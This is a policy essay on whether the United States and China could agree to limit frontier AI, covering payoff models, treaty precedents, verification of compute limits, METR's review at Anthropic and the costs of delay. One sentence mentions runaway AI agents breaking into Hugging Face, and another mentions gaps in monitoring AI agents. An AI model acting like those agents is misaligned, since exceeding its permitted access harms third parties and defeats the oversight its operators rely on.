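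Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each country if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. A country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with nothing. With those payoffs, it makes sense to hold back if there is more than a one in nine chance that the rival will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on an agreement could be good enough even if they are far from perfect. But that conclusion depends on how much worse a race is than mutual restraint. In the worked example, a country needs to be 40% confident that its rival will hold back at L = 250, and 86% confident at L = 210.

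Katzke and Futerman also describe a situation in which racing would be rational despite the danger. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if their country builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, they see a 20% chance that China will, which they think would be as bad as losing control, so they go ahead. An agreement that brought the risk from China below 10% would reverse the decision, without anyone having to put humanity's interests before their own country's.

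The argument is weakest where it treats a country as a single person. A coup would be a terrible loss for most citizens, but a leader who expected to carry it out might welcome it. A president facing an election may also prefer a popular boom now to a safer country in ten years.

Writing in Just Security on 17 November 2026, Martin and Kelly likewise argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. In the worked example, this holds once L reaches 200. Below that, both countries would still prefer mutual restraint to a race, but neither could count on it without penalties. Supporting their claim therefore requires an estimate of how bad a disaster would be, as well as the right model.

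Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, look for that threshold in a model where one country may be ahead. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and express the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. If the countries are level, the winner takes everything and technical uncertainty is low, their formulas make a mutual halt stable once the harm is about 1.6 times that value. At about 8.9 times, halting becomes a country's best choice whatever its rival does. If the loser still gets 30% of what the winner gets, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

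The result changes if one country is far enough ahead to have, say, an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. The country behind will then keep to a mutual halt only if the catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. The leader will hold back once the catastrophe is about 1.35 times as bad, even if its rival races. Between these two thresholds, a cautious leader may stop and be overtaken, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

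This gives some support to the argument in Lawfare that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, because a truce between equals preserves the balance of power. Roussel and colleagues warn, however, that evenly matched countries are also the most tempted to race if they don't fear catastrophe enough.

Consistent with these results, Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, concludes that China won't accept an agreement to slow down that leaves it permanently second. Suppose that in the worked example pacing preserved an American lead and split the prize 70 to 30, while a country racing alone still took 80. The United States would keep to the deal for any L above about 67, but China only for L above about 333. Salib thinks the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions, in effect a penalty for refusing, to win a mutual deal. Offering China a larger share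 would also work, and might be easier for its leaders to accept in public.

### A smaller risk or a larger prize

With different numbers, the same arithmetic supports racing. A sceptic who thinks all the chances of disaster in the worked example are ten times too high would move the boundaries from 200 and 300 to 2,000 and 3,000. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard a sudden leap to uncontrollable superintelligence as speculative, might accept the mathematics without seeing it as a reason to slow down. An optimist who puts the prize at 200 instead of 100 would double the original boundaries to 400 and 600.

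Soon after the Statement on Superintelligence came out, the American Enterprise Institute argued that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted by Roussel and colleagues). It pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a path to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. This is a strong objection to stopping alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement that also stops Alibaba.

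Other game theorists do find a prisoner's dilemma between the two countries. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) concludes that cooperation would bring the most economic growth but that in a single round both countries would choose to sabotage each other. Abraham and colleagues leave the question open. By their condition, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, where A is the value of getting AGI first, B is the value of getting it second, x is the chance that a careful country still wins against one that accelerates, and c is the shared cost of accelerating. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the left side is 24, so they would race unless they put the shared cost at 24 or more.

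People who fear extinction can answer that L has no obvious ceiling. At L = 10,000, racing against a pacer is a mistake if it raises the chance of disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points. This is a good reason to take even small risks seriously, but it also makes the result depend mostly on a speculative number. There is no record of past disasters from which to estimate L or the chance of disaster, so game theory can't settle this disagreement.

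One sceptical government is also enough to start a race. Suppose American leaders put L at 100 and Chinese leaders put it at 250. The Americans race whatever China does. The Chinese would have held back if the Americans had, but they expect the Americans to race, so they race too. Persuading only the more worried government therefore achieves little unless it is worried enough to hold back alone.

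Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried. They cite President Biden's 2023 executive order, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that year, and the AI safety institutes that followed. But Trump rescinded the order and called the dangers a hoax in September. Official concern can also fall, and a treaty has to last after the leaders who signed it have left office.

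### Two treaties that changed the incentives

Governments can change the payoffs. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency expected large net benefits for the United States even if it cut CFCs alone, which in terms of the example means its L was above 300. Many poorer countries had less reason to act, because they wanted cheap refrigerators and had other priorities.

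Giving up CFCs cost less when the Montreal Protocol was negotiated than it would have a decade earlier, because chemical companies such as DuPont could develop and sell substitutes. The treaty also made staying out expensive by barring members from buying CFCs from countries that hadn't joined, and later from selling to them. Poorer members had ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 a fund paid their additional cost of switching. China and India had refused to join, but did so after members agreed to create the fund. Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the treaty.

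AI has no comparable substitute. Narrow systems for medicine or engineering could provide some of the benefits of superintelligence, but a government that wants military supremacy won't accept better medical tests instead. The trade measures are easier to copy, because a few countries control the most advanced chips, and MIRI's draft treaty already relies on that control. Rich countries could also fund access to safe AI for those that gave up building their own, but the two largest developers would be much harder to persuade this way. Governments also still disagree about whether superintelligence is a danger at all, whereas they could see the damage to the ozone layer for themselves after British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985.

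The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, covers weapons that offer a military advantage. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology and commits other members to help. Many of them also rely on security guarantees, mostly through separate alliances with the United States. Japan and West Germany had the skills to build a bomb but less need for one while American forces protected them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine have them.

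In the worked example, a security guarantee reduces the harm to a country that holds back while its rival races. If an ally's help raised that country's share from 20 to 40, pacing would be its best choice at L = 250 whatever the rival did. Civilian access can reduce the gain from racing. If the racer had to give up enough of the benefits that its share fell from 80 to 65 and the pacer's rose from 20 to 35, the game would become a stag hunt at L = 100 instead of 200.

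The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries, including the United States and China, keep their weapons, but an AI agreement would have to restrain both the United States and China, and neither has a stronger ally to protect it from the other. Civilian access is also more dangerous with AI. A nuclear power station can't explode like a bomb, and its operator needs more equipment to make bomb material, but an AI model that helps a hospital may also be able to find flaws in military computers. Governments would therefore have to keep the model weights to themselves and share only the results of advanced AI or supervised use of it.

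Guarantees can also fail. Ukraine joined the treaty in 1994 and gave up the nuclear warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union, after Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. A country deciding whether to give up its best AI would take this into account.

### What Washington and Beijing did in late 2026

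The United States and China cooperated more on AI between September and early December 2026, but mostly where they had to give up little. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, alongside the dialogue on risks and benefits. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave the official Chinese account. The American text quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) is nearly the same, but uses Trump's term "super intelligence" instead of "AI".

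The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. In the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wu found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts thought these steps could keep problems from escalating. The two leaders still seemed to disagree about the danger. Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). Such remarks are weak evidence of how high either leader would put L, because leaders can make them without committing to anything, and a government that wanted its rival to slow down would have reason to sound alarmed.

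The incident channel could be very useful. If runaway American agents broke into a Chinese bank, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, officials in Beijing would need to hear quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. In the worked example, the channel would reduce the 30% chance of disaster when both countries race, but not what either gains by racing.

By 2 November the US and Chinese governments had held an official dialogue on AI and turned their talks into a standing arrangement. Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026) said the dialogue was described as their first official one on AI, although officials of both countries had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular exchanges between technical experts on how to assess and reduce the risks of AI models, with talks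 on red lines and limits on releases to follow only once these exchanges have restored some trust. This is sensible advice for a stag hunt, provided AI develops slowly enough to leave time for it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen notes that neither government had explained how the understanding would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

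Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which helps explain why the two leaders could agree. A president gains little by letting a machine start a war without approval, and could lose everything, so such restraint may be rational whatever the other side does. Keeping a person in every smaller decision is much less attractive to a general if the enemy's drones react faster. As Bessent described it, the understanding is firmest about major operations.

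Competition over the technology itself continued. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own, and that it was probably many years behind.

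If Salib is right, the American aim of staying ahead gives China a reason to reject any agreement that would preserve the current order. The chip controls could help if Washington offered to relax them in return for limits that both countries accepted. But that offer will be worth less as China learns to make its own chips.

We can't tell from this conduct which game the two governments are playing, because distrustful rivals race in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, an ABC News report from September, found that each country saw the other as the problem. None of the agreements announced at the two summits limits how fast either country may develop AI. If they ever agree on such a limit, good evidence that the other was keeping to it would be enough to sustain it in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would also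 need a penalty for breaking it.

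## Whether compliance can be checked

Verification is how parties to a rule or agreement confirm that others are keeping it, and how well it works depends largely on the rule. Inspectors can count the chips in a known building fairly easily, but they would struggle to find a new training method on somebody's laptop. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that rules can constrain frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The case for this is good for large training runs, although some of the best verification tools don't exist yet. It is much weaker for research.

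### What inspectors would have to confirm

Under a limit on training compute, inspectors have to confirm how many operations were used to train a model. A developer could report a false number, so inspectors need records that would expose it. Under a rule about how a data centre is used, they have to tell whether its chips are training a new model or running a finished one for customers (inference).

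If a law requires a model to pass safety tests before release, inspectors must check that the company gave them the model it will sell. Even then, the result is only as reliable as the tests. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider the science of such tests to be at an early stage.

A speed limit on AI-driven research is harder to check because inspectors can't measure the pace of research directly. They would have to estimate how fast a company's models are improving and how much of the work AI is doing. The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November avoids part of this problem, since inspectors would mainly need to know which model the researchers used and when, and they can find that in access logs.

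A halt requires most of these checks and also evidence that nobody has a secret project, where there is no declared site to visit.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reduces verification to four questions. Is each declared use of computing power what the developer says it is? Do the declared models have the properties that the rules require? Were the known data centres used for anything undeclared? Does anyone have a hidden data centre, or a large number of chips spread over many places? A regime needs all four answers, because a developer could pass an audit of one training run while conducting another, undeclared run in the same building.

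### The main methods

| Method | What it can show | How intrusive it is | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking chips from the factory | How many chips there are and where | Low for sales records, higher for counts on site | Possible now, given access |
| Inspectors on site | Equipment, wiring and what staff are doing | High | Possible now, given access |
| Satellite images and power readings | Large sites and how busy they are | Low from outside, moderate with meters inside | Satellites exist; suitable sensors need development |
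| Training records and partial re-runs | Whether a declared run happened as described | High, unless the checking computer keeps secrets | Needs development |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the chips' traffic matches their declared work | High, unless software does the analysis | Needs development |
| Features built into chips | A chip's location and what it is running | Low to moderate | Basic versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
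| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that the people involved know about | Moderate, and high for those questioned | Possible now |

Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Governments that wanted an agreement soon would have to let foreigners into their data centres, while those willing to wait some years might be able to rely on devices that reveal less.

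### Finding and counting chips

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each new chip as it leaves the factory and confirm its arrival at a data centre. They would then count the chips there and install cameras to make sure none left. Chips already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues propose that police and intelligence agencies look for them using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use and tips from insiders.

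Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. A hidden site may be hard to spot, and developers are learning to train one model across many sites, none of which has to be very large.

A chip could also help to prove where it is. Several servers in known places send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from within 300 kilometres of the server. This method reveals only the chip's general location and doesn't require anyone to visit. But the chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can make another machine answer in the chip's place.

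Satellites can photograph a large data centre's cooling equipment and power lines. Baker and colleagues treat such images as a supplement to stronger methods, partly because small sites look like any other building. An H100, the Nvidia chip that the draft treaty uses as its unit, draws up to about 700 watts. A hundred thousand of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling, but 16 need only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car.

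A power meter inside a declared site can show when the chips were busy and how much work they could have done. It is much less useful for telling training from inference, because a government could disguise one as the other.

Inspectors on site would see far more. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing them alongside staff at laboratories and data centres, with the right to question employees and examine equipment. It compares hiding an unapproved training run from them to taking off from an airport without the air-traffic controller noticing. That seems fair for a declared site, but a secret one would have no inspectors.

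### Checking what the chips did

Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating part of it. A developer normally saves copies of a model at intervals during training. It would store these copies, along with the code and data, in a form that nobody could alter later. Inspectors would pick a random stretch between two saved copies and rerun the training from the first to see whether it produced the second. The operator of a data centre would account for all its chips' time in this way, so that too few hours were left unexplained for a forbidden run.

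The inspectors' computer would have to hold some of the developer's most valuable secrets, so both governments would need to be sure that neither could steal from it. No such facility exists for this purpose. Researchers also need better ways to spot code and data designed to cheat the check, and to deal with small differences between honest runs of the same calculation.

Network taps copy the data passing between chips, and a secure computer compares this traffic with the declared work. Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest ones would need new hardware.

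Monitoring features built into chips could be the most accurate way to check compliance. Many chips already check their own software when they start and can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read. Such an area could let two governments test a model without either seeing the other's secrets. But a buyer has to trust the manufacturer, and China would have good reason to distrust a monitoring feature designed by an American company.

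A separate secure processor beside each chip might avoid some of these problems. It could save samples of the chip's memory or control which other chips it may connect to, and its case could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) still listed checks on chip use among the methods that need significant research and development.

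Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical without looking at what the chips are doing. They would let chips exchange data quickly within a small group, say 128, but only slowly with anything outside it. The slow connection could carry text to customers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. This is one of the more attractive options because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. However, a company could no longer combine groups of chips for a legitimate large job.

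### Relying on people

Anyone who works on a secret project can expose it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects because of their reports, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for AI whistleblowers, along with asylum for them and their families. Interviews also have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to question a plant's staff. Lie detectors are too unreliable to settle a case, though a suspicious result might justify a closer look.

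These methods cost little and are ready to use, but nobody knows how often they would work. A project with thousands of staff probably includes someone willing to talk, but a small team that believes it is saving its country may not. Such a team is least likely to be exposed in a state that punishes informers' relatives.

Baker and colleagues count six largely independent layers of verification: features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each layer independently caught half of all cheats, only one cheat in 64 would escape all six. But the first three could probably be evaded until engineers have done much more work on them, and with the three human layers alone, one in eight would escape. Even that is optimistic, because a small, loyal team would be hard to catch with any of the three.

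### A worked example

The time a cluster takes to reach a compute limit is the limit divided by the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed the developer achieves. An H100 can perform about 2×10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the low precision used in some training. If a developer achieves half of that, 1,000 chips perform 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, or 8.64×10<sup>22</sup> a day. They reach the draft treaty's upper limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 11.6 days.

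Suppose better methods then make training ten times as efficient, so the developer can build an equally capable model with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The same cluster can now train it in less than 28 hours.

| H100s | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time for an equally capable model after a tenfold gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 723 days | 72 days |
| 1,000 | 11.6 days | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |

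Before the gain, an inspector who visited the 1,000-chip cluster weekly would have arrived at least once during a forbidden run. Afterwards, the developer could start and finish the run between visits. The owner of the 16-chip cluster, the largest that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, would have needed two years to build the model and now needs less than three months.

Random checks also become weaker as runs get shorter. Suppose inspectors repeat 1% of the hours in the 1,000-chip cluster's records, and a false record always fails the check. They have a 94% chance of catching a run that lasts 278 hours but only a 24% chance of catching one that lasts 28, so the penalty needed to deter cheating nearly quadruples. They could restore the 94% chance by repeating about ten times as many hours.

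The biggest clusters need a different kind of check. With 100,000 chips, a single run up to the original limit takes less than three hours. To rule out one such run in a year, the operator would have to account for about 99.97% of its chips' time, which occasional inspections could not verify. Continuous monitoring or slow connections between groups of chips would be more realistic.

### Why research is harder to check than hardware

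The tenfold gain in the example has to come from research, and experiments leave few physical traces. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the methods behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, which is half the number the draft treaty allows without monitoring. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

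The other half are easier to detect, and even small-scale discoveries usually need larger tests, because many ideas work on a small model but fail on a big one. A secret group would eventually want more computing power, so Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. Someone could still make a discovery secretly on a small scale, but to use it they would have to build a large secret data centre or show the method to inspectors. This is a good answer as long as the big clusters are actually monitored.

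Researchers are also few enough to watch. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI, and informally guesses that if governments banned the work, total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, a year's worth of research would take 10 to 100 years.

That reasoning depends on people doing the research. Once AI can do it, a secret project needs chips and a copy of a capable model but hardly any experts who might confess to an inspector. Inspectors would then have to check how models are used as well as how they are trained. AI companies already screen customers' requests for other forbidden uses, and Scher thinks they could screen for AI research too without much trouble. Proving to a foreign government that the screening covers every chip would be much harder.

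Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms, some of which resemble ones used in other industries. Since 1978 American regulators have stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and AI developers could have resident auditors too. Software could read a company's code and report only possible violations, so that no person saw the rest. But inspectors would need to know that the software had read all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

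Scher thinks secret data centres remain the hardest problem. Searching for them could also do harm, because a government that can read researchers' messages and search their homes can use the same powers against its critics.

### What outside access has shown in practice

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* points out that companies don't have to disclose most of what an inspector would need to judge the speed of AI-driven research. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require companies to report confidentially to the federal government every quarter. They would have to give figures that an auditor could check, describe how people oversee automated research, and report important changes within four business days.

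The best evidence so far comes from METR's work as an embedded evaluator at Anthropic. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

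METR's main measure was an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR therefore estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had become about twice as fast, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

The estimate is less certain than it sounds. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. It is also weak evidence about messy work without clear answers. A law that allowed a company to speed up by no more than half would be difficult to enforce with this method, since plausible estimates fall both above and below that limit.

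METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, so an inspector who counted only chips and operations could have missed it.

The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of progress in training methods and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since helping rivals develop AI faster would make the race more dangerous, but the redactions also protect its commercial position.

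Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Such a check matters because a company that promises to use a slowdown for safety work should be able to prove that it did.

Access did reveal information that the public could not have found. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning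 threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey of staff.

METR depends on invitations to carry out its evaluations, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions might lose it access in future. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wants Congress to subpoena the full report. Congress could demand the evidence without publishing it, which would let someone outside the company check METR's judgment.

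In October METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents, so inspectors should not assume that a company's internal records are complete.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Once models solve nearly every task in a test, their scores can't show how much further they have improved. Anthropic's own tests are approaching that point.

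### Assurance and secrecy

Governments met a similar conflict between evidence and secrecy when they negotiated over nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each inspection was also a chance to spy. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a scientist. The two countries never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

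Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance, without limiting them. Data centres would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint office would compare them with lists of chips. He argues that if AI gets better at spotting violations in monitoring data, it will also get better at extracting secrets from the same data, and each country will then want to share less.

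Panda (2026) argues in *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, that AI planners can learn from two kinds of nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's civilian programme stays civilian, which is a reasonable model for monitoring data centres. Arms control treaties let rivals check each other, and their methods vary widely. Under one treaty, American inspectors spent years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory, while a worldwide network of sensors can detect nuclear tests without anyone entering a country's secret sites.

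Panda and McKeon think politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. Politics is probably also the main obstacle to inspecting declared AI sites, where inspectors could start work as soon as two governments let them in. Technology is more of an obstacle for small experiments, which no government yet knows how to find.

### Chips and models out of reach

Chip tracking fails if enough chips disappear on the way to their declared owners. One or two smuggled servers would not support a frontier training run, but thousands of smuggled chips might, and buyers can divide them among many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips in different places could train a large model together. Inspectors can slow the connections between chips they control, but not between chips they haven't found.

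Open-weight models create a gap in verification even if every chip is in its declared place. Someone who downloads a capable model doesn't need the large training run that inspectors are watching for. They can modify the model on a smaller cluster or, if it is good enough, use it to do AI research.

Any gap in tracking chips would widen as the supply of computing power grows. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. If inspectors always lost track of 1% of new chips, the computing power they missed would grow at the same rate. Training methods may also become about three times as efficient each year, according to the estimate used in MIRI's draft. Together, these trends would make the chips lost in one year about seven and a half times as useful as those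 lost the year before.

Governments can make some preparations before any agreement. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification methods. It also wants the Commerce Department's export-control bureau to track American chip sales. Records of where new chips go would be useful to almost any later regime, and they would be much harder to reconstruct after the chips had changed hands several times.

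## What restraint would cost in progress

Even if inspectors could enforce it, a regime that slowed AI development could delay cures and other discoveries and leave incomes lower. The size of the loss depends on which kind of progress the regime slows and for how long.

### Four kinds of progress

"Progress" in AI can mean more capable general models, or wider use of existing models by hospitals, firms and households. It can also mean growth in the whole economy, or specialised systems for science and medicine, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins.

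| Kind of progress | Pacing | Licensing | Halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More capable general models | Later, by months under current proposals | Each new model waits for approval | Stops above a set limit |
| Wider use of existing models | Continues | Continues unless the authority withdraws a model | Continues under monitoring, with ageing models |
| Specialised systems | Mostly continue | Continue unless they cross the threshold for review | Continue, though large ones need an exemption |
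| Economic growth | Small delay | Small delay if reviews are quick | Small loss at first, possibly very large after decades |

Economic growth from AI comes mostly from putting models to use, and use lags well behind what models can do. A bank that has not yet reorganised around last year's model loses little if next year's arrives six weeks late.

Much of the progress in medicine also depends little on the next frontier model. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a late-stage trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, and a pause in training frontier models would not change that. When a laboratory already has more ideas than it can test, extra laboratory time helps more than a more capable model.

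Stronger models could still do a great deal of good later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, millions more people would die for each year of delay.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that going ahead now leads to disaster with probability p, and that a disaster destroys all the value AI could bring. A delay lowers the probability to q but loses a share c of the value. Going ahead is then worth 1 − p and waiting is worth (1 − q)(1 − c), so the delay pays when

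p − q > c(1 − p)/(1 − c).

If the risk is 10% and a delay loses 1% of the value, the delay has to lower the risk by about 0.9 percentage points to make up for the loss. A delay that loses 5% has to lower the risk by 4.7 points, and one that loses 10% has to remove it entirely. A delay cannot be worthwhile if the percentage of value it loses is greater than the percentage risk. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% should therefore refuse a delay that loses 1% of the value, however well researchers use the time.

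A reasonable guess for the loss from a one-year delay is 1%. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If advanced AI could eventually have saved all of them, a year's delay loses at least that share. This is true even if clinical trials take years. If cures arrive five years after the AI, delaying the AI by a year still delays the cures by a year.

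The risk of dying during a delay varies widely around the average. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 0.1% chance of dying in the next year, and so risks little by waiting. Someone of 90 may have a 15% chance. At p = 10%, no improvement in safety could make a year's wait worthwhile for that person's own survival, though many people of 90 would accept it for their grandchildren.

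The rule also assumes that nothing else gets worse during the delay. If the delay adds a 1% chance of some other catastrophe, such as a pandemic that better AI would have stopped, the required reduction doubles to about 1.8 points. A rival may catch up. Developers may also keep improving chips and methods during a pause in training, which could cause a dangerous jump in AI when the pause ends.

Counting future generations has the opposite effect. A year is a tiny part of a future that might last for millions of years, so almost any lasting reduction in the risk of extinction would justify a year's delay.

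### How much risk growth can justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much danger people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. Society can stop at any point and keep what it has gained. Jones finds that it should continue until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. An average American's year of life is now worth about $250,000, or six years of consumption. Using the AI is therefore worthwhile for a while, but people value their lives more as they get richer, so eventually they should stop.

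How soon society should stop using the AI depends on how much good extra money does. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, the best time to stop in Jones's model is after 40 years of growth. By then consumption has risen 55-fold, and humanity has run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If wellbeing instead has a ceiling, the best time to stop is after about four and a half years, under one standard assumption. Consumption then rises by 57%, and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is doubled from 1% to 2%, society should not use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both yearly risk figures for illustration.

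His second model treats AI as a single gamble that permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. With the same ceiling on wellbeing, people should accept at most a 4.9% chance of extinction. Even infinite wealth would raise the limit only to 7.1%. But if AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit would be 29%, because an extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra dollar does.

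These limits come from comparing using AI now with never using it, so they are a poor argument against a delay. Someone who would accept a 29% risk rather than never have AI should still wait a year if waiting loses 1% of the value and lowers the risk by just over 0.7 percentage points. Jones notes that it may be best to wait while safety work can still reduce the danger. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses and, after correcting an error in 2025, found that some pause is best in certain cases.

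### Waiting in order to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In its example, the technology has a 20% chance of eventually causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology by then could not switch back. The damage in each would be one to five times what it produces.

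Every year without a disaster is weak evidence that the technology is safe. After 20 years without one, the estimated chance that a disaster is still to come falls from 20% to about 8%. The best plan is to start with the industries where harm would be smallest and let others adopt the technology as confidence grows. If the old technology grows by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if the new one grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

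In the model, a more powerful technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage if it goes wrong. A short wait also loses only a small part of its benefits when most of them lie far in the future. Companies left to themselves adopt it too fast because they don't bear all the harm.

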